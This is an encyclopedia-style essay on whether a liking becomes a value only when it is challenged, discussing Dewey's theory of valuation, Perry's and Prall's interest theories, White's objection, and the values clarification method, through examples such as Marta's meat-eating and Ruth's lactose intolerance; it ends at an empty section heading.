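# Likings and values: whether a preference becomes a value only when it is challenged, and what follows for learning what people want

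## What it means for a liking to become a value

People like many things without ever having thought about them, such as a food, a tune or a seat by the window. They also hold values, which they will explain and defend if asked, and which they use to judge their own and other people's behaviour. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how a liking becomes a value, or whether it needs to. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) gave the fullest version of one answer, that a liking becomes a value only when it is challenged. Others hold that anything a person likes already has value, that values are the desires a person approves of on reflection, or that people can value something deeply without ever reflecting on it. The dispute matters in practice because anyone trying to learn what people want has to decide whether to go by what they happen to like or by what they would defend.

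### Liking, preference, desire and value

Suppose Marta has eaten meat all her life and enjoys it. She has never considered whether she should. One evening her nephew, who has stopped eating meat, asks whether she thinks eating it is right.

Before the question, Marta had a liking, also called an immediate preference, which is a directly felt favourable attitude to something, held without any judgment that it is good. She also had preferences in the ordinary sense, which are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y", and the comparison can rest on taste, habit, price or principle. Marta may prefer lentils to liver while liking neither. She may one day prefer bean stew to beef stew for reasons of conscience and still enjoy the beef more. An observer can therefore learn little about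 what a person likes from a preference alone.

A desire is a pull towards something the person wants to get or bring about. Marta desires a burger when she smells a grill; she likes it when she bites into it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he no longer enjoys, and the experiments in *Wanting, liking, and preference construction* found that how strongly a face motivated people and how likeable they found it could diverge. (Dewey himself used "desire" for something more deliberate, closer to a plan.)

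A value is something a person not only wants but takes to be worth wanting. The parties to the dispute disagree about what it means to take something to be worth wanting. If Marta thinks her nephew's question over and concludes that nobody should eat animals, most of them would agree that she has acquired a value. Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997), in *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, call this process moralization, in which a morally neutral activity takes on a moral quality and a preference turns into a value. In this version of Marta's story, though, it is her new refusal to eat meat that becomes a value, and her old liking for meat may remain.

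Rozin and colleagues found some evidence that a value may be more than a very strong liking or aversion. In 1987 they collected questionnaires from people who avoided meat or were reluctant to eat it, and analysed 103 of them. They compared 36 people who had started for moral reasons with 26 who had started for health reasons. The moral group found meat more disgusting and rejected a wider range of animal foods, scoring 23.8 against 19.9 on a scale that ends at 27. The researchers also expected the moral group to rate the taste, smell, texture and appearance of meat lower, but the combined ratings were 13.4 and 15.5 out of a possible 36, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both groups rated meat low, so liking had probably faded in both. The sample was small and self-selected.

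### "I like this" and "this is worth liking"

Philosophers call an attitude non-cognitive if it cannot be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* gives desires and emotions as standard examples, and uses "direction of fit" to explain how they differ from beliefs. If the sky is clear, a belief that it is raining is mistaken, while a desire for rain is only unsatisfied. Marta's enjoyment of a steak is non-cognitive in this sense, because the facts cannot contradict it.

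If Marta says "I like steak" only to please the cook, her statement is false about her and implies nothing about the merits of steak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* similarly distinguishes saying that one dislikes something from booing it. Both express the dislike, but only the first asserts that one has it. Dewey held that neither kind of utterance is yet a value judgment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, a child who shouts "goody!" at an ice cream cone is voicing a liking, and a child who says "I like ice cream" is reporting one.

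Saying that something is worth liking claims more than saying that one likes it. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of his 1929 book *The Quest for Certainty*, Dewey contrasted pairs of words: enjoyed and enjoyable, desired and desirable, satisfying and satisfactory. A person who calls a meal satisfying is reporting what happened, while a person who calls it satisfactory is asserting that it "meets specifiable conditions" and predicting that it will continue to meet them. Food poisoning that night can show that the prediction was wrong. Dewey compared this to the difference between observing that somebody has eaten a thing and judging that it is edible, which requires knowing what it does to the body. He called simply holding something dear "prizing" and judging whether it deserves to be held dear "appraisal".

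Not everyone accepts that "this is worth liking" makes a factual claim. Emotivists hold that calling something good mainly expresses approval, much as a cheer does, so they think this sentence expresses another attitude rather than a belief. An emotivist can still distinguish Marta's first unthinking enjoyment from her later defence of it, but would see both as attitudes. Dewey would see the first as a feeling and the second as a testable judgment.

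### Four kinds of challenge

A challenge is anything that keeps a person from simply acting on a liking, such as a conflict with another liking. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey imagined a man who at different times enjoys talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating his meals and reading a book. As long as he can enjoy each at its own time, he has no reason to rank them. When he can have only one, he has to compare what each offers, and his choice depends on his situation. If he has eaten well and seldom gets to hear music, he will probably choose the concert, but if he is starving, he will choose the food.

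An obstacle or a bad consequence can have the same effect. Someone who eats ice cream out of habit runs out, and must now consider whether it is worth a trip to the shop. Someone else works out that ice cream causes their stomach aches, and weighs giving it up against taking pills or buying a lactose-free brand. In both examples, which come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Dewey, the person made no value judgment until something interfered.

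The remaining kind is another person's question, which Marta faces. It differs from the other three because nothing physically prevents her from finishing her dinner. The question stops her only if she feels she owes an answer, so it seems to depend on something she already cares about, perhaps animals, her nephew's good opinion, or being consistent.

A single habit can face several challenges at once. Among the meat avoiders whom Rozin and colleagues surveyed, the reasons that most often drew strong agreement were that a diet without meat is healthier (43.7%), that eating meat wastes resources in a world where people are starving (38.2%), and that it involves the killing and the suffering of animals (35% each).

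### Three readings of the claim

"A liking becomes a value only when it meets a challenge" can be a claim about words, origins or authority. People who argue over it often have different readings in mind, and support for one reading doesn't necessarily support another.

As a claim about words, this specifies which attitudes should be called "values". Usage varies. Rozin and colleagues reserve the word for attitudes with a moral component, so someone who gives up beef purely for the sake of her heart has changed a preference. Dewey could say she has a value, since she has weighed the consequences. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed a theory of ten basic values found across cultures, describes values in Schwartz (2022) as beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations. By that standard, even a well-considered opinion about beef is too specific to be a value and can only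 express a broader one, such as benevolence or security. All of them could agree on every fact about a person and still disagree about whether she has a value. Dewey thought it proper to reserve the word for what judgment has approved, but he called the choice "a minor matter", and it is hard to see what experiment could bear on it.

The claim about origins is different, because it could turn out to be false. On this reading, a person does not value what they like until some trouble causes them to. Dewey wrote that certain conditions have to hold "to transform a satisfaction into a value", which sounds like a description of a process. Drawing on interviews, Rozin and colleagues suggest that strong experiences, such as seeing animals slaughtered or losing a relative to lung cancer, can set off moralization, as can a book about animal rights. They did not claim to have found the mechanism.

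Schwartz explains the same events differently. He writes that values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of their values when a choice has conflicting implications for different ones they already cherish. If he is right, the nephew's question only made Marta notice a value she already had. She could not easily tell the difference herself, since on either account the value would seem to her to have begun at the dinner. Evidence from before the dinner would help more. If she had been refusing veal for years without quite knowing why, Schwartz's explanation is the better one.

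Upbringing also casts doubt on the claim that a preference becomes a value only when it is challenged. According to Rozin and colleagues, earlier research found that parents pass on values to their children more effectively than preferences. A child of convinced vegetarians might therefore come to hold the value without meeting any difficulty over meat. Dewey offers a partial reply in *Educational Values*, where he warns that standards adults teach directly tend to stay verbal. His example is a man who speaks correctly about classical music but whose real measure is the ragtime he grew up enjoying. An inherited value might likewise be only talk. But the chapter's remedy is direct experience, such as repeatedly living through what kindness means, and that need not involve a challenge.

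On the reading about authority, the claim concerns which likings can rightly guide what people do, whether the person's own conduct or somebody else's. Bare likings, Dewey wrote in *The Construction of Good*, "profess no authority to direct". Nobody can dispute that Marta enjoys beef, but repeating that she likes it does not settle whether she should go on buying it. Psychology can describe what people do once they have moralized something. *The Process of Moralization* notes, for example, that moralization licenses censure and draws the attention of governments, but no survey will establish whether the censure is justified.

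The authority reading matters most, but it has an obvious difficulty. If somebody snatches Marta's plate away for no reason, her enjoyment of the dinner seems a good reason to complain, whether or not she has examined it. A defender can reply that enjoyment gives a weak reason by default, which reflection may later confirm or cancel. That is sensible, but it concedes that likings have some authority before anyone challenges them.

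### Actual and possible challenge

It also matters whether the challenge must actually happen. Marta could have a twin with the same attitudes, knowledge and ready answers who has never sat next to a vegetarian. If only an actual challenge turns a liking into a value, Marta has a value and her twin does not, just because of where they happened to sit. That may be acceptable in a claim about how values originate, since chance does affect people's histories, but it looks arbitrary in a claim about what authority values have.

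If the mere possibility of a challenge made a liking a value, every liking would be a value, because someone could question any of them. An account that counts possible challenges therefore needs a condition on their outcome, for example that the liking would survive being questioned.

The actual version also has to specify which responses to a challenge make a liking a value. Marta might defend her liking with reasons, give up meat, or change the subject and carry on as before. The last response is common enough that researchers have tried to model it. Faunalytics' *How Eating Meat Becomes a Moral Issue* describes a push-pull model in which the pleasure of eating meat and the wish to conform pull people away from seeing it as a moral matter. If a challenge were enough by itself, even a liking that Marta gave up in shame would count as one of her values. Dewey avoided this by connecting values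 only with likings "that judgment has approved", so a liking has to survive the challenge to become a value.

Surviving a challenge is an imperfect test of whether a liking has become a value. A person may keep a liking after a challenge because she examined it honestly or because she is good at making excuses. Dewey himself observed that people who enjoy something tend to justify themselves by asserting that it is a value.

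### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

People who study choices and opinions use three terms that partly match these distinctions. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. A reflective preference is one that the person has after considering reasons, alternatives and consequences. Marta may order beef every Friday but tell a survey that she would rather eat less of it. After a month of reading and thinking, she might hold either preference.

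A doctor, a legislator or someone fitting a statistical model to records of choices needs to know which of the three to look for, because good evidence of one can be poor evidence of another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest named Erna politely declines the last apple in the basket, though she would have taken it had there been an orange as well. An observer who saw only the first choice would wrongly conclude that she would rather have no fruit than an apple. Choices also reflect people's concern for others, their views on justice and their loyalty to traditions, and the same entry gives this as a reason to doubt that any one notion of preference can be tied closely both to what people choose and to what is good for them. If whatever people like is thereby of value to them, the observer's main task is to separate their likings from these other influences.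 But the observer needs their reflective preferences if only what survives examination has authority, and those are the hardest to learn. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines "ideally considered" preferences as the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and fully informed, without errors of reasoning. There seems to be no easy way to work out what Marta's would be from her present preferences and circumstances.

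## Dewey's answer: values arise when a liking runs into trouble

Dewey's account of motivation began with activity, whereas most theories in his day began with desire: a person lacks something, wants it, and acts to get it. Babies kick, cry and grab before they want anything in particular, and adults get through much of the day on habit. Deliberate wanting and judging start when this activity breaks down. Dewey developed his account of what happens next over some thirty years, chiefly in *Democracy and Education* (1916), *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) and *Theory of Valuation* (1939).

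### From habit to a tested liking

The ice-cream eater in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy whose stomach aches made her think again, here called Ruth, goes through every stage of the process. At first she eats ice cream most evenings out of habit. She already "values" it in the sense Dewey called prizing. He meant something a person does more than something she feels. Ruth prizes ice cream when she reaches for the cone, rolls the ice cream around on her tongue and goes back for more.

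According to Jennifer Welchman's (2010) chapter *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey thought that people neither form desires nor act on them as long as nothing is in their way. Welchman gives the example of a parent who always puts her daughter to bed at eight. When the parent notices that it is eight o'clock, she acts out of habit, and adding a separate desire to put the child to bed would explain nothing further. Even a hungry newborn cries at first without any idea of getting milk. The baby can cry in order to get milk only after noticing that crying brings it.

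Then Ruth's stomach begins to hurt. At first she only feels that something is wrong, and she may put up with it for weeks. Dewey presented *The Quest for Certainty* in the Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series. Another lecturer in the series summarised the general theory behind this stage as the view that practical need first made people think, when instinct and habit had failed them, whereas Aristotle had supposed it was wonder.

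Ruth now has to work out what her problem is. The aches might come from stress or from something in her supper. She notices they follow ice cream, and discovers that she cannot digest lactose. Dewey regarded this ordinary causal inquiry as part of valuing well, because someone who misdescribes a problem will probably solve the wrong one. If Ruth had blamed the sugar, she might have switched to a sugar-free brand and stayed ill.

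Next, Ruth imagines solutions. Dewey described deliberation as a thought experiment in which a person tries out courses of action in her head before committing to one. Ruth could give up ice cream, take pills that prevent the symptoms, or buy a lactose-free kind. She asks whether the pills have side effects and whether the lactose-free kind tastes good. These questions matter to her because of other things she already likes and dislikes. In Dewey's view, judgment means considering more of her likings, along with information about causes and effects, rather than overruling them from outside.

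People can also deliberate about their goals. In Welchman's example, a mariner who sees a storm ahead decides to head for port. One port is very safe but will delay the voyage and cost him money, another is less safe but quicker, and his home port would give the crew time with their families. Reaching port is his goal, but he can still judge it because it is also a means of continuing the voyage, which is itself a means to something else. If he has time, he might ask what his ranking of the ports reveals about his character, and whether he likes what he sees. According to Welchman, he is then making a moral judgment, which is a practical judgment that takes account of what a choice will do to the person who makes it.

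After deliberating, Ruth judges that eating lactose-free ice cream is better than eating the ordinary kind and either taking pills or suffering for it. Dewey thought that all value judgments have roughly this content, even when they look like plain descriptions such as "x is good". They are predictions that if someone acts in a certain way, certain consequences will follow and the person will value them.

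After making this judgment, Ruth no longer reaches for whatever is in the freezer. She looks for the lactose-free tub and knows why. This is desire in Dewey's deliberate sense, a "union of prizing and appraising". With years of practice, it becomes taste, or "liking for a reason". A novice and a connoisseur may like the same thing, but the connoisseur can pick out the features she likes. She has also tried enough similar things to be fairly confident that she won't later discover something that spoils it.

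Finally, Ruth eats the new ice cream. She is testing a hypothesis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy paraphrases as "try it, you'll like it". If the ice cream tastes of chalk, or if the aches continue, her judgment was wrong and she has to think again. Even if she likes it, she holds the judgment provisionally, since later experience may count against it.

This last stage makes Dewey's theory empirical, but it also raises an objection. Ruth tests her judgment by seeing whether she values the result, so the final test still seems to be a liking. Dewey could accept that. Her liking for the new ice cream differs from the old habit because she knows what it depends on and what it leads to. Under Dewey's theory, she can always ask whether she ought to like the result, so any liking is settled only until she has a reason to question it.

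### Why trouble should be necessary

Dewey's *Educational Values* gives a reason to doubt that Ruth could have compared ice cream with yoghurt without a stomach ache to prompt her. His example is a man who has to choose between a concert and a meal. While the man is absorbed in either, Dewey wrote, it is literally "invaluable", because it has no amount of value to compare with another. Once he has to choose, he measures each by what it contributes to some further end, such as relieving his hunger, so there are no degrees of value "at large".

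Dewey used this argument against educators who wanted to rank school subjects by worth. Science can serve an army, a factory or a hospital, so its value as a means depends on who is using it and for what. In *The Construction of Good* he extended the point to life in general and dismissed a fixed table of values. He thought serious moral conflicts usually arise between things that a person has found satisfying, and seldom between something clearly good and something clearly bad, which is why no table drawn up in advance can settle them.

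The argument shows that ranking requires a choice, but not that the choice must involve trouble. People rank things in imagination all the time. Someone can decide which of two job offers she would take before she has received either. Dewey might answer that an imagined choice already contains a conflict. But then "trouble" includes every comparison, and the claim that people compare goods only when in trouble is barely informative.

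Another reason came from Dewey's quarrel with two rival theories. Some philosophers located values in an eternal order that people know by reason or revelation. Others, whom he called empirical, held that being enjoyed and being a value are the same thing. Dewey thought the weakness of each theory led people to the other. Enjoyment alone gives people no direction when they need it, so they turn to eternal standards. Those standards are too remote from ordinary life to guide anyone, so people either return to enjoyment or fill in the standards with whatever their institutions already approve of.

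Dewey took his alternative from the history of science. He thought modern science began when investigators stopped treating their direct perceptions as knowledge and started treating them as material for experiment. He proposed treating enjoyments the same way. Before we have thought about them, they are "problematic goods", and they become values "when they re-issue in a changed form from intelligent behavior". Ruth's pleasure in ordinary ice cream was always a problematic good in this sense, although she couldn't have known it until her stomach hurt.

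Dewey objected that supporters of the empirical theory themselves believe in cultivating some tastes and not others. If liking is all there is to value, he argued, one liking is as good as another and they have no grounds for this. They can fairly reply that Ruth dislikes stomach aches more than she likes ice cream, so a theory that recognises only likings and dislikings still gives her a reason to change. But this reply leaves out that her dislike of stomach aches had no bearing on ice cream until she discovered that ice cream caused them. She needed inquiry to discover this and could not have done so just by paying attention to the taste.

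### What Dewey claimed about values

Dewey was more committed to the authority reading of "a liking becomes a value only when it meets a challenge" than to the other two. Early in *The Construction of Good* he used "values" to mean "whatever is taken to have rightful authority in the direction of conduct". He compared people who treat liking as enough to a child who tries to settle what is desirable by repeating "I want it". Calling a thing desirable, by contrast, makes a claim on what people do in future.

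His use of "value" changed between the two books, which shows his indifference to the reading about words. In 1916 he called the man's untroubled enjoyment of a symphony an intrinsic value, and said that conflict with dinner reduced it to a means. In 1929 he said that untroubled enjoyment was not yet a value but could become one through inquiry. Both books describe the same sequence of events, in which a person enjoys something, something interferes, and she starts to compare and judge.

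On the origin of values, Dewey comes closest to the slogan in *Theory of Valuation*, where he writes that "Valuation takes place only when there is something the matter". Eames (1961), in *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive in Dewey's Theory of Valuation*, quotes the sentence with its context, which narrows its meaning. Dewey went on to explain that valuation involves inquiry, because a person forms an aim that she expects to supply some lack or resolve some conflict. By "valuation" here he meant appraisal, so the sentence describes when people start judging what they like. It leaves open whether what they liked beforehand was any good.

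Dewey also thought that trouble alone does not turn a liking into a value. In *The Construction of Good*, judgment's approval has to come "after examination of the relation upon which the object liked depends". Trouble matters because it usually provokes this examination, but as Eames notes, Dewey gave no guarantee that a person whose enjoyment is disrupted will start to think. Ruth, for example, could have gone on eating and complaining for years.

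Judgment alone is not enough either. *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963) sums up his position as the view that being desired is necessary but not sufficient for being desirable. On this reading, someone who concludes from reading criticism that opera is worth liking, but never comes to want to hear any, would have at most a correct opinion about opera. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, adds a behavioural test that fits this reading well. Dewey measured how much people value an end by the care they take over the means to it, and gave little weight to how highly they speak of it.

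McDonald argues that Dewey left room for things to be valuable for their own sake, even though he judged every goal by its consequences. An inquiry that goes well ends in satisfaction, which people value both for itself and for what it leads to. But McDonald goes too far when he describes enjoyments as being for Dewey values "in and of themselves", because *The Construction of Good* uses those words for the habit of mind that Dewey was attacking. McDonald is more accurate when he qualifies this claim by saying that candy may have immediate value but not ultimate value, once its effects on teeth and diet are considered.

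### Eames's dilemma

All this works only if a non-cognitive liking can turn into a testable judgment, and Eames thought that Dewey never adequately explained how it does. Dewey sometimes wrote that enjoyment "passes insensibly and inevitably into appraisal", which suggests that the change goes unnoticed. Elsewhere he wrote that people start thinking because of a felt difficulty, a confused and conflicting situation that he called "precognitive". Eames thought the first description was oversimplified compared with the second, and that either one left Dewey with a problem.

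Suppose that liking and judging are different in kind. Then Ruth's enjoyment is complete before she thinks about it, and her judgment is something separate that comes later. Dewey would have to explain how the judgment can agree with an enjoyment that existed independently of it, which is the traditional problem of matching ideas to a reality outside them.

Eames saw two ways the theory could collapse if liking and judging differ only in degree. Judging may be just another kind of immediate feeling, which would make Dewey a subjectivist and Ruth's conclusion about lactose-free ice cream one more thing she feels. Or liking may already be a rudimentary kind of thinking, in which case thought includes everything and Dewey is an idealist. Eames thought all of these interpretations were wrong, but he found passages in Dewey that encourage each of them, and he held Dewey partly responsible for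 them.

Dewey eventually decided that direct valuing and evaluation differ in emphasis, not in kind. He said so in a footnote to an essay published in 1949, when he was about ninety. He called the distinction "one of phase in development" and admitted that he had separated the two too sharply in some earlier writings. He still thought he had had a good reason, because other writers kept attributing the features of plain liking to judgment.

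Eames tried to rescue this answer with ideas from elsewhere in Dewey's philosophy. The most useful is that feelings have causes and consequences whether or not anyone has noticed them. Ruth's enjoyment was connected with her digestion from the first spoonful. When she later judges that the ice cream is bad for her, she puts into words a connection that already existed, so there is no gap for her to bridge. Another is that the same living person enjoys, suffers and reasons, and continues to feel while reasoning.

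This seems to explain correctly how a judgment can be about a liking, at least in cases like Ruth's. It explains less well why the judgment should have more authority than the liking. A connection between ice cream and pain is a fact, and Ruth can state it and still ask what she should do about it.

### What remains of "only"

The 1949 footnote makes it harder to believe that a liking becomes a value only when it meets trouble. If liking and appraisal are phases of a single development, there may be no moment when one ends and the other begins. Dewey had already conceded much of this in *Experience and Nature*, where he wrote that after the first "dumb, formless experience" of a good, later perceptions of it contain "at least a germ of critical reflection". On this account, Ruth had started reflecting by her second cone, before anything had gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy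 notes that Dewey thought hardly any adult likings were wholly primitive, as an infant's are.

Expert taste is another difficulty. An experienced cook tastes a sauce and knows immediately that it is good. Nothing has gone wrong and she does not deliberate. Dewey wanted to count this as a judgment with authority. He called such intuitions "the funded products of much thoughtful experience", meaning that she is drawing on inquiries she carried out long ago. That is plausible, but it means a liking can have authority when nobody challenges it, provided that it grew out of earlier challenges to other likings. The liking of Marta's twin, who has good answers ready but has never had to give them, might have authority on the same condition.

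Dewey also hoped that schools would make reflection a habit. Someone with that habit would examine a new enthusiasm before it hurt her. The better this education worked, the less people would need trouble to start them thinking.

The claim that a preference becomes a value only when it is challenged fits worst with a passage in *Educational Values*. Dewey writes there that a hungry, healthy child needs no explanation of what food is good for, while a sick child who refuses to eat does, as does one who prefers candy to vegetables. He thought the same about lessons, and wrote that when pupils are genuinely absorbed in Latin, their interest is itself proof that Latin has value. "Some goods are not good for anything; they are just goods," he added, since otherwise the question of what things are good for would never end. Philosophers such as David Prall and Ralph Barton Perry, who held that anything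 liked or of interest to someone already has value, could have agreed with most of this.

Two claims narrower than the slogan are still useful. People seldom appraise a liking thoroughly until something makes it hard to carry on as before. And when there is a real question about what to do, liking something does not settle it. Neither claim implies that unchallenged likings are worthless. Dewey's example of the sick child suggests a presumption in their favour until there is evidence of trouble.

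### White's objection: desirable, but not obligatory

In a 1949 article on Dewey and a fellow pragmatist, C. I. Lewis, the American philosopher Morton White attacked the claim to authority itself. He compared Dewey's definition of the desirable, as he read it, to the way we define colour. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, but when we call something really red we mean that it looks red in normal conditions. Similarly, the desirable is what people desire in suitable conditions, when they understand the causes and consequences of the thing they want. This definition gives "desirable" a respectable empirical meaning. But the fact that a shirt is red doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, and White saw no reason why a fact of the same form about desire should.

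The comparison was awkward for Dewey because in *The Construction of Good* he had put "this is enjoyed" in the same class as "this is red", as a report that is simply correct or incorrect. He then claimed that judgments of the desirable have a "de jure" quality, meaning that they concern what is rightful and not only what is so. White complained that Dewey's definition put these judgments back in the same class as those reports.

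White argued that no definition of moral judgments in empirical terms preserves their status as obligations. Sinclair (2014), in *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment*, warns against confusing this objection with the familiar accusation that someone has derived an "ought" from an "is", because White did not accuse Dewey of a faulty inference. For example, Ruth would be foolish to ignore what she has learned about lactose, but Marta's nephew may think it would be wrong for Marta to eat meat, even if she understood all the consequences and still wanted it.

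White did not think Lewis had escaped the problem. Sánchez García (2017) explains in *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory* that Lewis agreed with Dewey that judgments of value are empirical, but distinguished them from judgments of what is right and just, which he thought empirical facts alone could never determine. White considered this an improvement on Dewey, but pointed out that Lewis recognised only two kinds of knowledge, empirical and analytic (knowledge of how meanings are related). Judgments of what is right would therefore have to be analytic or not be knowledge at all. Sánchez García replies that White misread Lewis, who meant that such judgments depend on facts together with principles that people adopt for practical reasons. If White was right about both men, a pragmatist who keeps ethics empirical cannot account for obligation, and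 one who separates obligation from experience can no longer claim to know what is right.

The debate that followed took decades. Lewis replied in a lecture the same year, but it was not published until 1969, after his death, and Sánchez García finds no sign that White had taken notice of it even in 1999. Dewey also wrote a reply that was published only after his death. White answered it in *Desire and Desirability* (1996), almost half a century after his original objection.

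Sinclair uses Dewey's reply to reject White's demand. He thinks White was right that Dewey connects scientific and moral inquiry in normative terms, but wrong to treat the result as a failed theory of obligation. Scientists constantly make judgments such as "it is advisable to try this experiment", an example from *The Construction of Good*. These judgments guide what they do, and later results can show that the advice was bad. Dewey's judgments about what people should do are of the same type. Sinclair describes them as fallible directives for dealing with problems that disrupt human activity. He thinks White assumed that describing and prescribing are logically separate, which Dewey's account of inquiry does not allow.

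This is a good defence of Dewey's consistency, but it gives White much of what he wanted. A directive for solving a problem is useful to someone who has the problem. Ruth has a problem, but Marta doesn't if her nephew's question leaves her unmoved, even though the animals may have one. Dewey's view still bears on such cases, because he wanted people to revise their judgments in the light of the consequences for everyone. He also argued in 1930 that obligation has its own root in moral life, separate from the pursuit of what is good. If he was right, examining her own likings will not tell Marta everything she owes to others. Judging a liking after it runs into trouble explains how she could come to value something, but her obligations would need a further explanation.

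### Values clarification: seven tests for the classroom

Dewey's ideas reached many American classrooms in a simplified form. In *Values and Teaching* (1966), the educators Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon proposed a method called values clarification, which used seven tests to decide whether a person really holds a value. She must have chosen it freely, from among alternatives, and after thinking about the consequences of each. She must be glad of the choice and willing to affirm it in public. She must act on it, and do so repeatedly. An attitude that failed any test was only a "value indicator", a category that included interests, feelings and aspirations.

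The teacher's job was to supply the challenge, which in Dewey's example had come from a stomach ache. A teacher could do this at any time, about anything. If a pupil mentioned that he liked hunting, the teacher might ask whether he had considered other ways of spending his weekends, or whether he would tell his friends how he felt about it. The teacher was not supposed to praise or correct the answer.

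Critics accused the method of relativism because the seven tests concern how a person came to hold a value and what she does about it, not whether the value is good. A bully who has thought about the alternatives, is proud of his choice and acts on it every day could pass all seven. In 1975 Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied how moral reasoning develops, objected that a pupil caught cheating could defend himself by saying that his own ranking of values made cheating right for him.

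Raths, Harmin and Simon had anticipated something like this. In a classroom conversation in their book, a pupil asks if the class may decide for itself whether to be honest in tests. The teacher answers that the pupils can decide what to value, but that tests in this classroom will be honest. The teacher keeps order and respects the authors' wish not to indoctrinate children, but also concedes the critics' point, because the rule about honesty comes from the teacher and not from the seven tests for a value.

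The charge does less damage to Dewey. He thought that a value judgment implies predictions and can therefore be wrong, so a pupil who judged cheating worthwhile would have to find out what it did to his learning, his character and his classmates. Teachers using values clarification asked the pupil to consider consequences but had no test for whether he had got them right. But if the pupil discovered every consequence and was still content to cheat, Dewey could appeal only to the harm done to other people, and he would need the explanation White found missing, of why the pupil is obliged to care about that harm.

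## The view that being liked is already being of value

In *Theory of Valuation*, Dewey considered a man who is delighted to hear that he has been left a fortune. Dewey held that no value exists until the man begins to want things he could do with the money. Many people would find this odd, because the man's delight seems good from the first minute, whatever he decides to do next. David Prall and Ralph Barton Perry, two American philosophers of Dewey's time, thought that liking the news is enough to give it value.

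Prall argued in *A study in the theory of value* (1921) that a thing's value consists in somebody's liking it. He began by saying that most people already believe this, but vaguely and half-heartedly, because it sounds weak or sentimental when they say it outright. His example was a cat, who values cream and warmth although she probably cannot form a judgment about either. Value therefore requires a creature that can respond with feeling, but not one that can reflect. If Prall was right, a challenge cannot be necessary for value, because the cat values cream even though nobody can ask her to justify liking it.

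Perry's *The Definition of Value* (1914) gave the view a more general form. He used "liking" for everything that draws a creature towards an object, including love, hope, desire, enjoyment and the effort to keep or get it. "Disliking" covered hatred, fear and avoidance. He called both "interest" and included interests that are not currently active, so Marta still likes beef when she is asleep. In Perry's view, an object has value to the extent that it fulfils an interest. By the time of his *General Theory of Value* (1926), he defined value as "any object of any interest", as quoted by Eames.

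### Why liking might be enough

Perry reached his definition partly by rejecting others. He argued that explaining "good" as "good for" or "good of its kind" works only when somebody already wants the result or admires the kind. A thing may be good only for the rubbish heap, and a man can be a perfect specimen of a drunkard. The English philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness is a simple quality that, like yellow, cannot be defined. Perry replied that people easily agree on which things are yellow, but not on which things are good. When he set aside an object's shape, its relations to other things and people's attitudes to it, he could find no other quality that "good" might name.

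Perry also argued that value, when we look for it closely, seems to be in us rather than in the object, as dullness does. We call a day dull or a place tiresome, but on reflection we find the dullness in the person who is bored. The blue of the sky, by contrast, belongs more clearly to the sky the harder we attend to it. This is weak evidence for Perry's view, because it rests on his own introspection, and a reader to whom a sunset's beauty seems as much a part of the sky as its colour has no reason to agree.

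Perry's answer to the charge of relativism is stronger. Moore had pointed out that if "good" means "liked by me", two people who argue about whether something is good are talking about different things. Perry agreed, and defined good in terms of anyone's interest rather than the speaker's. Marta and her nephew can then both accept that beef has value for her and disvalue for him. These are facts about the two of them, and either could be wrong about them, but agreeing on them doesn't settle what to cook.

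The view also explains why giving up a liking can be a sacrifice. Suppose Marta decides that eating meat is wrong, gives it up, and misses it. If an enjoyment becomes a value only when judgment approves it, it is unclear what she has lost, because her judgment rejected her enjoyment of beef. On Perry's account, she has lost something of value for something she thinks matters more. That seems a more accurate description of what people go through when they give up a pleasure on principle.

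### How Perry ranks values

If every liking confers value, a whim seems to count for as much as a lifelong commitment. Perry's critics wanted to restrict value to certain likings, such as those that satisfy a person's whole self after reflection, or those that a community shares. He answered that these likings differ from others only in conferring more value. A person who thinks before acting considers each of her interests, and so will probably satisfy more of them. He argued that anyone who insists on a different standard is defining value by that standard.

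Perry treated the beliefs behind a liking in the same way. A woman may admire a piece of lace because she thinks it is handmade, and stop admiring it when she learns a machine made it. Her liking was neither true nor false, but it rested on a false belief. He agreed that likings based on true beliefs are superior, because they last longer and often bring more than one good. If someone wants a medicine because he thinks it will cure his cold, and it does, he gets both the medicine and the cure.

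This accounts for most of what Dewey valued in appraisal. Ruth's switch to lactose-free ice cream, for instance, satisfied both her taste for ice cream and her wish to be free of pain. Perry would only add that the old ice cream always had some value too. His account is less convincing when an illusion is never discovered. If the woman never finds out that the lace isn't handmade, her admiration may last as long as if it were. Perry could say that she misses the separate value of knowing the truth, but on his own theory, knowing the truth has value only if someone has an interest in it.

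In *General Theory of Value*, Perry proposed three measures for comparing values. Intensity is how strongly someone is interested in a thing. Preference is which of two things she favours. Inclusiveness concerns how many interests a thing satisfies, where one thing is better than another if it satisfies all the same interests and at least one more.

Suppose Marta is cooking one dish for herself and her nephew, and would enjoy beef stew, fish pie or mushroom pie. The smell of beef makes her hungriest, so the stew ranks highest on intensity. If she were choosing only for herself, she would pick the fish pie over either of the others, so it ranks highest on preference. All three dishes would satisfy her wish for a good dinner, but only the mushroom pie would also satisfy her nephew's, so it ranks highest on inclusiveness. Each of these likings counts without anyone having to show that it is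 justified.

Perry's measures can disagree, so he needed a reason to give one of them priority. He relied on inclusiveness for his account of the highest good, which brings people's interests into harmony. But inclusiveness, read strictly, ranks one dish above another only when it satisfies every interest the other does and more. If Marta hated mushrooms, the beef would satisfy only her and the mushroom pie would satisfy only her nephew, so inclusiveness could not rank them.

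### Prall and Dewey on thought in liking

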